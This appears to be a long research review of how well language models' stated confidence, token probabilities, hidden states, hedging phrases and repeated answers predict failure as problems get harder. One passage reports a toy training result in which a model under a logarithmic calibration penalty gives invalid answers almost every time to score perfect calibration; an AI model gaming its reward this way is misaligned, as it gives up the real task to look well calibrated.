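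Models lower their forecasts less than they should after failing. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, and let it see its earlier results. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A model's decisions can therefore respond to failure more strongly than the probability it reports, so a sweep could usefully record both.

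A model's past results can be more informative than its stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* describes a method that looks up how the same model did on similar tasks. The method's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of stated confidence, and 0.05 higher among questions of equal difficulty. Another model's record did not provide the same information, which suggests that stated confidence does not reflect some of what makes a question hard for a particular model.

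### Too little movement with difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures this insensitivity most clearly, with a test called LifeEval. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the true probability for any guess, so difficulty can vary while the kind of question stays the same.

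On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the 11 models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which allowed a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with average confidence of 80.5% and accuracy of 92.0%. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points from the easiest questions to the hardest, while confidence fell by 46.

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does, so overconfidence grows, while people tend to be underconfident on easy questions.

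Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against difficulty. Because the models' guesses were close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does as problems get harder, and a slope of 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about the same whether its margin was one year or twenty.

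LifeEval is a favourable case because the question includes the margin and the uncertainty is about the world. In a 3-SAT sweep, the model would have to predict where its own reasoning breaks down.

The table compares LifeEval with other pairs of easier and harder tests. The trivia figures are estimates based on the accuracy and ECE that Yoon and colleagues report, and on the assumption that the models were overconfident in nearly every bin. The Qwen3-8B row comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model after training it to be calibrated.

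| Model | Easier and harder test | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in confidence (points) | Confidence fall as share of accuracy fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax-9B | TBLite, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23.6 | about 22 | about 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.4 | about 17 | about 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 10.5 | about 8.5 | about 80% |
| Average of 11 models | LifeEval, 20 years and 1 year | 82.4 | 46.3 | 56% |
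| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA, NonambigQA | 23.6 | about 8 | about 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for calibration | Math500, MinervaMath | 39.1 | 9.7 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | TriviaQA, NonambigQA | 20.1 | about 3 | about 16% |

Confidence fell by less than accuracy in every row, with the drop in confidence ranging from about 16% to 90% of the drop in accuracy. The rows differ in too many ways to tell what causes this variation. For example, the models estimated their confidence on the terminal tasks before attempting them, but gave the other estimates along with their answers.

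A correlation can't replace this kind of comparison. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that calibration error was higher where accuracy was lower. The correlation between the two was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. But an overconfident model would get −1 whether its confidence stayed the same or fell exactly half as fast as its accuracy.

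For advance warning, where confidence starts to fall matters more than how far it falls. Perfectly calibrated confidence would give no warning, because it would stay at 100% for as long as accuracy did. To give one, confidence would have to be badly calibrated in a particular way, starting to fall while the model was still solving every problem. The studies in the table compare whole tests or widely spaced difficulty levels, so they can't show whether this happens.

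Calibrated confidence could still help by revealing a small loss of accuracy with fewer problems than scoring the answers would require. With 100 problems per level, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 94% is only 1.4 times its standard error. If confidence fell by the same four points and varied between problems with a standard deviation of 8 points, the fall would be 3.5 times its standard error. This only works if the model reports its confidence in small enough steps. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' estimates and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5%.

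### Estimates during a task

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. It estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its solution.

All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average over the course of a task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The final estimate was significantly better at ranking successes above failures than the one after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about each task.

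The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. This difference separated the two groups early in a task, but confidence on the failed tasks later caught up. A monitor that flags drops in confidence would therefore miss many failures. Flagging confidence that rises slowly might work better, though Barkan and colleagues did not test this.

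Most OpenAI models did become better at ranking as they worked, and several Sonnet models recovered much of their ranking ability when they reflected on the finished solution.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge question set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though their accuracy was almost the same (73% and 72%).

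The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which R1-Distill-Qwen explored other answers or backtracked, the model's ECE rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing only its hedging phrases had a smaller effect.

They also interrupted the models after each tenth of their reasoning and made them answer. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, while the ordinary models' showed no consistent improvement. But forcing the reasoning models to continue past their normal stopping point did not reliably help. The reasoning models also rarely gave a confidence below 55%, which would leave them very overconfident on levels where accuracy is near zero.

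Mei and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals their average confidence minus their accuracy, so confidence must have risen by about 5 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more.

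On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. The study's preprint, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), also examines questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that reasoning past a certain length makes models overconfident. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four prompts, ranging from one that asked for an immediate answer to one that asked for a thorough solution. The table shows their results, with average confidence calculated from the other figures.

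| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Thorough, with checking | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values cannot be right. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can never be smaller than the overconfidence. With no reasoning, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044. The claim that calibration gets worse and then better depends on these values.

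In the other columns, the model was almost certain of every answer, and thorough reasoning halved its overconfidence by making more of its answers correct. Overconfidence grew between the second and third prompts, but each prompt had only about 40 to 50 usable answers, too few to conclude much from an 8-point drop in accuracy. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and hesitant responses may have been unusable more often.

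Yoon's results probably differ from Mei's partly because Yoon and colleagues mainly compared little or no reasoning with a normal amount, while Mei and colleagues compared a normal amount with more. The two studies agree where they overlap, since forcing models to reason for longer did not reliably help in Yoon's study either. Difficulty probably matters too. The models answered Yoon's factual questions correctly about half the time or more, whereas Mei found the clearest harm on questions that the model got wrong however long it reasoned.

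*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) comes closest to a difficulty sweep. It asks models to find as many solutions as they can to tasks that have several. As the tasks got more complex, models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though the share of solutions they found dropped sharply, while models that reasoned at length lowered their confidence. In LifeEval, reasoning models' confidence also followed difficulty better than chat models' confidence. On the software repairs, however, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

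Some reasoning usually makes stated confidence more responsive to difficulty, but more reasoning can make a model surer of wrong answers it can't correct. This complicates a difficulty sweep, because models tend to reason for longer as problems get harder, at least until they near the collapse. The longer reasoning could raise confidence when it should fall. A study should therefore record reasoning length along with confidence, and repeat part of the sweep with a different reasoning budget.

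Asking for a review afterwards may be more useful than asking for longer reasoning. In one of Mei's examples, a model gave a wrong date with 75% confidence, then lowered its confidence to 20% when asked in a new session to find flaws in the reasoning. Such reviews reduced calibration error for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but increased it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A prompt to look for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, which would improve calibration on hard questions without helping the model tell right answers from wrong ones. To warn of abrupt failure in a difficulty sweep, the review would have to lower confidence more at some difficulty levels than at others.

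### Training for calibration

Ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rewards a model only for right answers, so it has nothing to gain from admitting doubt. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adds a penalty for misstated confidence. If the model states confidence q, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = z − (q − z)².

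The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and its stated confidence is 70%, its average reward is 0.49. If its stated confidence is 95%, the average drops to 0.43. In general, a model with success probability p gets the highest average reward when its stated confidence is p. That reward is p², so it also rises as the model solves more problems.

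On hard problems, where the model is unsure, a badly chosen confidence penalty could make accuracy collapse. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes doubt more heavily. Suppose a model has a 34% chance of success and reports it honestly. Its average reward is about 0.12 with the Brier penalty but −0.30 with the logarithmic one. It would then do better under the logarithmic penalty to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence, for a reward of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports this result in a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE 0.02.

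RLCR makes confidence more accurate on average, but confidence still falls too little as problems get harder. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to how the model expressed confidence before training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 20% has little chance to learn when 20% would be right.

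Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. For each training question, the original model writes 50 responses. The confidence target for a response is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average across all 50 is 0.4, the same as the success rate. Because 61% of the raw targets were 0 or 1, the training set is balanced to include equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses in this set but reasoning only from the right ones. Reinforcement learning follows as before.

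The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics tests similar to its training data and eight tests of other kinds, mostly factual questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

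Both stages help, but they help less on unfamiliar tests, where ranking hardly improves. With CalibSFT, the model's average confidence on a test also follows its accuracy more closely. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the mathematics tests and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the others.

Calibration is still worse on harder tests. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma4-E2B. With RLCR alone, its ECE was 0.08 on Math500, 0.18 on the competition problems of OlympiadBench and 0.30 on MinervaMath. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered these to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.13, but ECE on MinervaMath was more than twice that on Math500.

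Anyone using such a model in a sweep needs to know which difficulty levels it saw in training. If it trained on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to ten disks, it could learn to state low confidence whenever it sees eight or more. Its confidence would then fall at the right place on that puzzle, but this would not be evidence that it could anticipate a collapse on a new puzzle. They also need to measure the collapse point again after the training, since RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the mathematics tests from 59% to 65%.

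## Reading confidence from the reasoning and the hidden states

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. They can use the probability of each token, phrases such as "wait" and "I'm not sure" in the written reasoning, and the hidden states, which exist before the model writes its first word. These signals need little compute because they all come from a single attempt. The main obstacle is limited access to the probabilities and hidden states. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models returned no probabilities. Hidden states are available only for models with public weights.

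### Entropy, margin and log-probability

Suppose a model writes each Tower of Hanoi move as three tokens: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Each token has three candidates, with probabilities invented for this example.

| Token | Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Log-probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Peg it leaves | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
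| Peg it goes to | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Token entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the candidate tokens. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and with three candidates it is at most ln 3, or about 1.10. The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely candidates. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability of the token the model writes, which here is the most likely one.

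The two pegs have the same log-probability. The peg the disk leaves is the less certain choice by margin, but the peg it moves to is less certain by entropy. A study that reports only one of these measures may therefore miss a change in another.

None of these measures separates uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about wording. If a model is equally likely to start a sentence with "So" or "Therefore", the entropy at that word is 0.69 nats, even though the choice doesn't affect the answer.

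### Why an average can miss the collapse

Researchers often average a token signal over the whole response, which can completely hide a collapse. Consider again a model that gets 99% of its Tower of Hanoi moves right, and suppose it also gives each move a probability of 99%.

| Disks | Moves | Average confidence per move | Sum of log-probabilities | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
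| 5 | 31 | 99% | −0.31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 99% | −2.56 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99% | −10.28 | 0.003% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on single moves at every puzzle size, and its average confidence per move stays flat while its accuracy on whole puzzles collapses. The sum of the moves' log-probabilities tracks the collapse, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For eight disks, the sum is −2.56, which gives a chance of e^(−2.56), or about 0.08, of getting all 255 moves right.

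The sum is much less useful for free-form reasoning, because every choice of wording lowers it. A hundred harmless choices between "So" and "Therefore" lower it by 69, far more than the 1,023 moves in the table do. On a long chain of thought, the sum mostly measures length. It works best on a final list of moves in a fixed format.

Taking the highest token value instead of the sum or average has a similar problem, because a longer response has more chances to contain an extreme token. *U-Space* (2026) describes an experiment that lengthened responses without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Two uncertainty estimates moved in opposite directions because they combined the token values differently.

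When the number of steps is known, the average log-probability per step at an easy level can still be used to forecast accuracy at a harder one. If the average is −0.001 per move at five disks, where the model solves 97% of puzzles, then the log-probabilities of the 1,023 moves for ten disks should add up to about −1.02, which implies 36% accuracy. This forecast assumes that moves are as reliable in a large tower as in a small one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves were less reliable in large towers, so the forecast would have been too optimistic.

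### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Which part of a response is best to measure also depends on how the model fails. Thoria and colleagues calculated entropy, margin, log-probability and two related measures over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of each response, and over the whole response. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from ten numbers, the average and the most extreme value of each measure.

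They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. PR-AUC is high when the classifier can flag most of the failures without flagging many successes, and random guessing gives a score roughly equal to the failure rate.

In what they call committed failure, the early text is the most informative, and including later text makes the prediction worse. They attribute this to the model settling on a wrong approach early and then writing confidently. For Gemma 4 31B on LiveCodeBench programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the whole response. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and the prediction keeps improving as more text is included. For GPT-4o on MATH-500 mathematics problems, PR-AUC rose from 0.38 with the first 128 tokens to 0.55 with the whole response.

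Thoria and colleagues found committed failure in 14 of 23 cases and persistent uncertainty in nine, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same criterion to classify cases as committed and to test their prediction for them. In both, some early stretch of the text had to do better than the whole, so all 14 committed cases were bound to agree. Choosing the best of several stretches also favours early text by chance. The pooled advantage of early text in these 14 cases was only 0.013, and the 95% interval included zero in at least nine of them.

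Four of the 23 cases are difficulty levels of MATH-500 for Gemma 4 31B, which is the closest this study comes to a difficulty sweep. Early text was more informative on the easier levels but made practically no difference on the hardest. The model may therefore fail differently as problems get harder, although the groups are too small to establish this. If it does, a signal taken from the first 400 tokens could work at one level and fail at the next.

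The method also needs a moderate failure rate. Thoria and colleagues excluded cases with failure rates below 15% or above 60% if the classifier did little better than chance. Qwen3.5-9B failed only 1.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so the classifier had almost no failures to learn from. Llama 3.1 8B failed 63.4% of the science questions in GPQA, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.40. In a difficulty sweep, the usable levels would mostly be those where accuracy is already falling. A classifier trained on those levels could still score responses from easier ones, but it would need a separate test to show that its scores mean the same thing on problems the model solves.

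### Uncertainty where errors begin

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for where reasoning goes wrong. They split a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model's responses to competition problems into paragraphs. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each paragraph as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. Average token entropy rose sharply in the paragraph where valid reasoning turned invalid. More than 85% of these transitions came in the first 30% of the response.

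The 85% figure partly reflects how much the model writes after the error. Wrong responses ran much longer than right ones, mostly because the model kept building on its mistake. If a solution would normally take 40 paragraphs, an error in paragraph 20 comes halfway through, but if the model continues to paragraph 100, the same error comes 20% of the way through.

The spike also coincides with the error instead of preceding it, but that is early enough to help with the current attempt. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed responses from the last valid paragraph, more than 20% could still reach the right answer. Their correction method tries alternative continuations whenever the entropy at the start of a paragraph is high compared with the earlier text of the same response. This relative threshold would be a poor signal for a difficulty sweep, because if entropy doubled everywhere on harder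 problems, the threshold would double too and the number of alarms would stay the same.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how much the token probabilities change from one position to the next. Its instability signal is this change plus the entropy, and each response's score is the signal's highest value. On 300 GSM8K problems, the score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 for two small models. For one of them, the change alone gave about 0.52, so most of the score's predictive power for that model came from the entropy. Longer responses have more chances for a spike, but that can't explain the whole result, because the first 50 tokens alone gave 0.61 and 0.67.

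A spike in instability did not always mean failure. In a separate run of 100 responses, the answer was right 46% of the time when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response and 14% of the time when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that early instability leaves time to recover. But the 14% is only two right answers out of 14 responses. The same model also solved about 38% of the problems in this run and only 12% in the main one, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. On ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, higher instability went with right answers instead. Most of the errors there occurred in stable responses, so a measure of instability could not catch them.

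Other studies differ on whether the beginning or the end of a response is more informative. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Zhu and colleagues and trained a small neural network on only the sequence of token confidences. Stretches of 64 tokens near the end generally separated right from wrong responses best, which helps in judging a finished response but comes too late to warn of failure. Both findings can be true, since an error can begin early and show most clearly as the model approaches its answer.

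A model's confidence in its final answer can also be misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher log-probability for the answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) found that small models' token probabilities were more concentrated in right responses than in wrong ones from the first steps on. This may be because the right responses were to easier problems. However, the researchers also had the models write several candidates for each step and kept the most confident one. This generally raised accuracy above that of a single pass, and most of the gain came from the early steps.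 Problem difficulty can't explain the gain, because the candidates were all for the same problem.

The shape of the whole uncertainty curve also helps predict whether an answer is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarizes each response by features such as the slope of its uncertainty curve and how close the curve is to a straight line. These features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 on GSM8K and a set of logic problems. Uncertainty fell over the course of both right and wrong responses, so a falling curve alone doesn't show that an answer is right.

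### Reasoning length

The number of tokens in the reasoning is the easiest signal to obtain. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, even after adjusting for difficulty. They suggest that high-entropy tokens, where the reasoning could branch in several directions, play a large part in this. Althoubi, describing their results, reports that length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. *U-Space* reports that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four tests, though the lengths overlapped a lot.

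Devic and colleagues attribute the length signal to reasoning training, but Althoubi disagrees. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correct answers equally well with Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. The highest AUROC for length in Althoubi's study, 0.965 on one test, came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that answer format, such as multiple choice or open-ended, explains how well length predicts correct answers better than reasoning training does.

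Reasoning length is hard to interpret as problems get harder. An eight-disk answer has about eight times as many moves as a five-disk answer, so the text should get longer even if the model is equally sure of both. Dividing the length by the number of moves would help. The larger problem is that reasoning gets shorter again near the collapse. If short reasoning is taken as a sign of confidence, the model would seem more confident just as it starts to fail. Interpreting length therefore requires the whole curve of length against difficulty, including the point where length starts to fall.

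### Hedging phrases

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, counted phrases in the reasoning of four open models. For each model, they chose the phrases that best predicted whether the answer was right and sorted them into confident ones, such as "exactly" and "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "wait" and "I'm not sure". They then divided each response into stages, typically 50, and compared the densities of the two kinds of phrase.

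The main rule predicts failure if uncertain phrases outnumber confident ones in a large enough share of the stages so far. On competition mathematics, it was 82% to 89% accurate, depending on the model. On LiveCodeBench, the first 2% of the reasoning was enough to separate solved from unsolved problems with 97% to 100% accuracy.

However, the 2% is a share of the finished response, whose length a monitor can't measure while the model is still generating it. The first 2% is 40 tokens in a 2,000-token response and 400 in a 20,000-token one. The rule counts a stage as confident if neither kind of phrase appears in it. Longer stages are more likely to contain a "wait", so length can influence the result from the first stage on. Repeating the test with the first 40 or 400 tokens of every response would show how much of the accuracy remains.

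Hedging does seem to carry some information about whether an answer is right, beyond what length provides. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong answers, adjusting for length, model and problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong answers had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second task the estimated difference was 0.82, but its standard error was 0.83, so the true difference could be zero.

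Hedges may also precede useful checks. A model that writes "wait", checks a step and finds it correct warrants more confidence than one that keeps hedging without checking. *SELFDOUBT* therefore proposes the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking as a signal. This ratio can be computed from text alone, which is an advantage with commercial models. But it requires the full reasoning, and a provider that hides or summarizes the reasoning may remove the phrases the ratio counts.

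### Classifiers on the question's hidden state

A hidden state is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that a model computes for each token at each layer. Zhang, Fu and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the last token of each question, before the model had started its answer. They trained linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and predict failure if the total passes a threshold. The classifiers predicted whether the model would solve a question with 97% to 99% accuracy.

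If this worked along a difficulty sweep, the user would have a forecast for every problem with very little extra computation. But the test was easy, because its questions came from the same competitions as the training questions. The researchers mixed about 120 questions from four mathematics competitions of unequal difficulty and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. With only about 24 test questions, a single error would lower the score by about 4 points, so a figure like 98.9% must be an average over repeated tests.

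Several checks in the study show what the classifier might depend on. The table gives the range across four models and two kinds of linear classifier, except in the bottom two rows, which are controls that don't use hidden states.

| Questions | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four competitions, mixed | hidden state | 97–99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | hidden state | 89–96% |
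| GPQA (science) | hidden state | 81–94% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | hidden state | 77–94% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | hidden state | 70–89% |
| Four competitions, mixed | name of the competition | 63–67% |
| Four competitions, mixed | length, format and notation | 56–72% |

The competition's name alone is clearly not enough to reach 97%. But questions within a competition such as AIME get harder from first to last, so a classifier that estimated each question's difficulty would do much better than one that used only the competition's name, even if it had no information about the model's abilities. Zhang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may partly reflect difficulty.

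Accuracy was lower within single tests, though some of these figures are rough. The GPQA accuracies are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test set had only 16 questions.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes linear probes for difficulty ratings on 60 model variants. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe on the hidden states of the prompt ranked problems almost the same way for four models, with rank correlations of at least 0.926. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in the probe's output. When the researchers shifted one model's hidden states along the probe's direction, the probe's output for later layers changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not, so the model may not use the information that the probe found.

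The agreement between models is a problem for forecasting a collapse. Models fail at different sizes of the same puzzle, so a forecast has to reflect the limits of the particular model. A difficulty estimate that is nearly the same for all models can only rank the problems, and the user still has to find out where in that ranking the model starts to fail.

### Results on unfamiliar tests

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test. They collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models, trained their classifiers on ten sets of questions, and tested them on six other sets. The subjects included mathematics, medicine, law and finance.

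| Signal | Best average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full text of the reasoning | 0.672 |
| Hidden states during the reasoning | 0.659 |
| Token probabilities | 0.639 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 |

A classifier that is 97% accurate on balanced data would normally have an AUROC close to 1, so these results are far worse than those on the competition questions. Much of the gap probably comes from the different test sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also calculated the AUROC within each test set before averaging, so differences in difficulty between sets could not raise a classifier's score. More complicated classifiers did not reliably do better than simple ones. The researchers suspect that the hidden states they used, which summarize whole stretches of reasoning, contain too little information.

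Separating good from bad attempts at a single task is harder still. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, compared repeated attempts by the same AI agent at the same task, mostly in software. Early in an attempt, monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 and classifiers on hidden states were also weak, though the signals improved later. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping attempts early would be worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Deciding in advance which tasks should get more computation worked better, and it requires only a difficulty estimate.

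### From easy problems to harder ones

To give advance warning, a classifier trained on easier problems has to work on harder ones. There is little evidence that such classifiers do. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on Humanity's Last Exam, where models fail most questions, and applied it to GSM8K and AIME. It flagged 90% to 100% of the questions that the models went on to fail. They do not report the number or rate of false alarms for this test, and a classifier that flagged every question would score 100%. They also tested transfer from a very hard exam to easier tests, which is the reverse of the direction required for advance warning.

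Training on the easy problems of GSM8K did not work because, according to Zhang, Fu and colleagues, the models failed too few of them for the classifier to learn what failure looks like. This problem can be worse in a difficulty sweep, where there may be no failures at all below the collapse. Khanmohammadi and colleagues included a step from easier to harder mathematics, with GSM8K among the training sets and the competition problems of MATH among the test sets. But they also trained on nine other datasets and did not raise the difficulty in controlled steps.

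A classifier trained on problems from both sides of the collapse could learn from the labels that eight disks in a Tower of Hanoi prompt mean failure. In that case, its accuracy would not show whether the hidden states change before the collapse. The same problem arises with models trained to state their confidence.

A fairer test would train the classifier on several other puzzles, each with difficulty levels below and above the point of collapse, and then apply it to a puzzle it has never seen. A second classifier, given only the problem size and prompt length, would show how much of the result comes from those two features. If the hidden states contain a warning, the predicted risk of failure should rise on the new puzzle while the model is still solving it. The risk should also rise at different problem sizes for models that collapse at different sizes.

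## Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

A model that is unsure may give different answers when given the same problem several times. Researchers can measure this disagreement for any commercial model, without token probabilities, hidden states or an answer key. The model has to pick its tokens with some randomness, so the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, must be above zero.

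### Three measures

The simplest measure is how often the sampled answers agree. In an example from *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The most common answer, D, got 40% of the votes. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, only the two Ds match, so pairwise agreement is 10% and disagreement is 90%.

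To compute semantic entropy, one first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" count as the same answer. One then computes the entropy of the groups' shares, which here are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2:

−(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 1.92 bits.

The right answer was B. When the model answered only once, it chose D with a token entropy of zero, so its uncertainty showed only in the repeated answers.

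Five answers can split in just seven ways, which makes both measures coarse.

| Split of five answers | Matching pairs out of ten | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 3 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 2 | 1.52 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1 | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0 | 2.32 |

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) argues that five answers are enough for the most informative distinction, between full agreement and any disagreement. It also points out that if answers are letters or numbers, grouping them by meaning is the same as exact matching. Grouping longer answers requires a second model or a similarity measure.

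Rewording consistency measures whether a model gives the same answer when a problem is written differently. Bao and colleagues gave models seven versions of each problem, for example with the conditions in another order, as a dialogue or in Chinese. On a problem about a complex number, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no answer twice. Seven responses make 21 pairs. One pair of Es and three pairs of As match, so consistency is 4/21, or 0.19, and inconsistency is 0.81.

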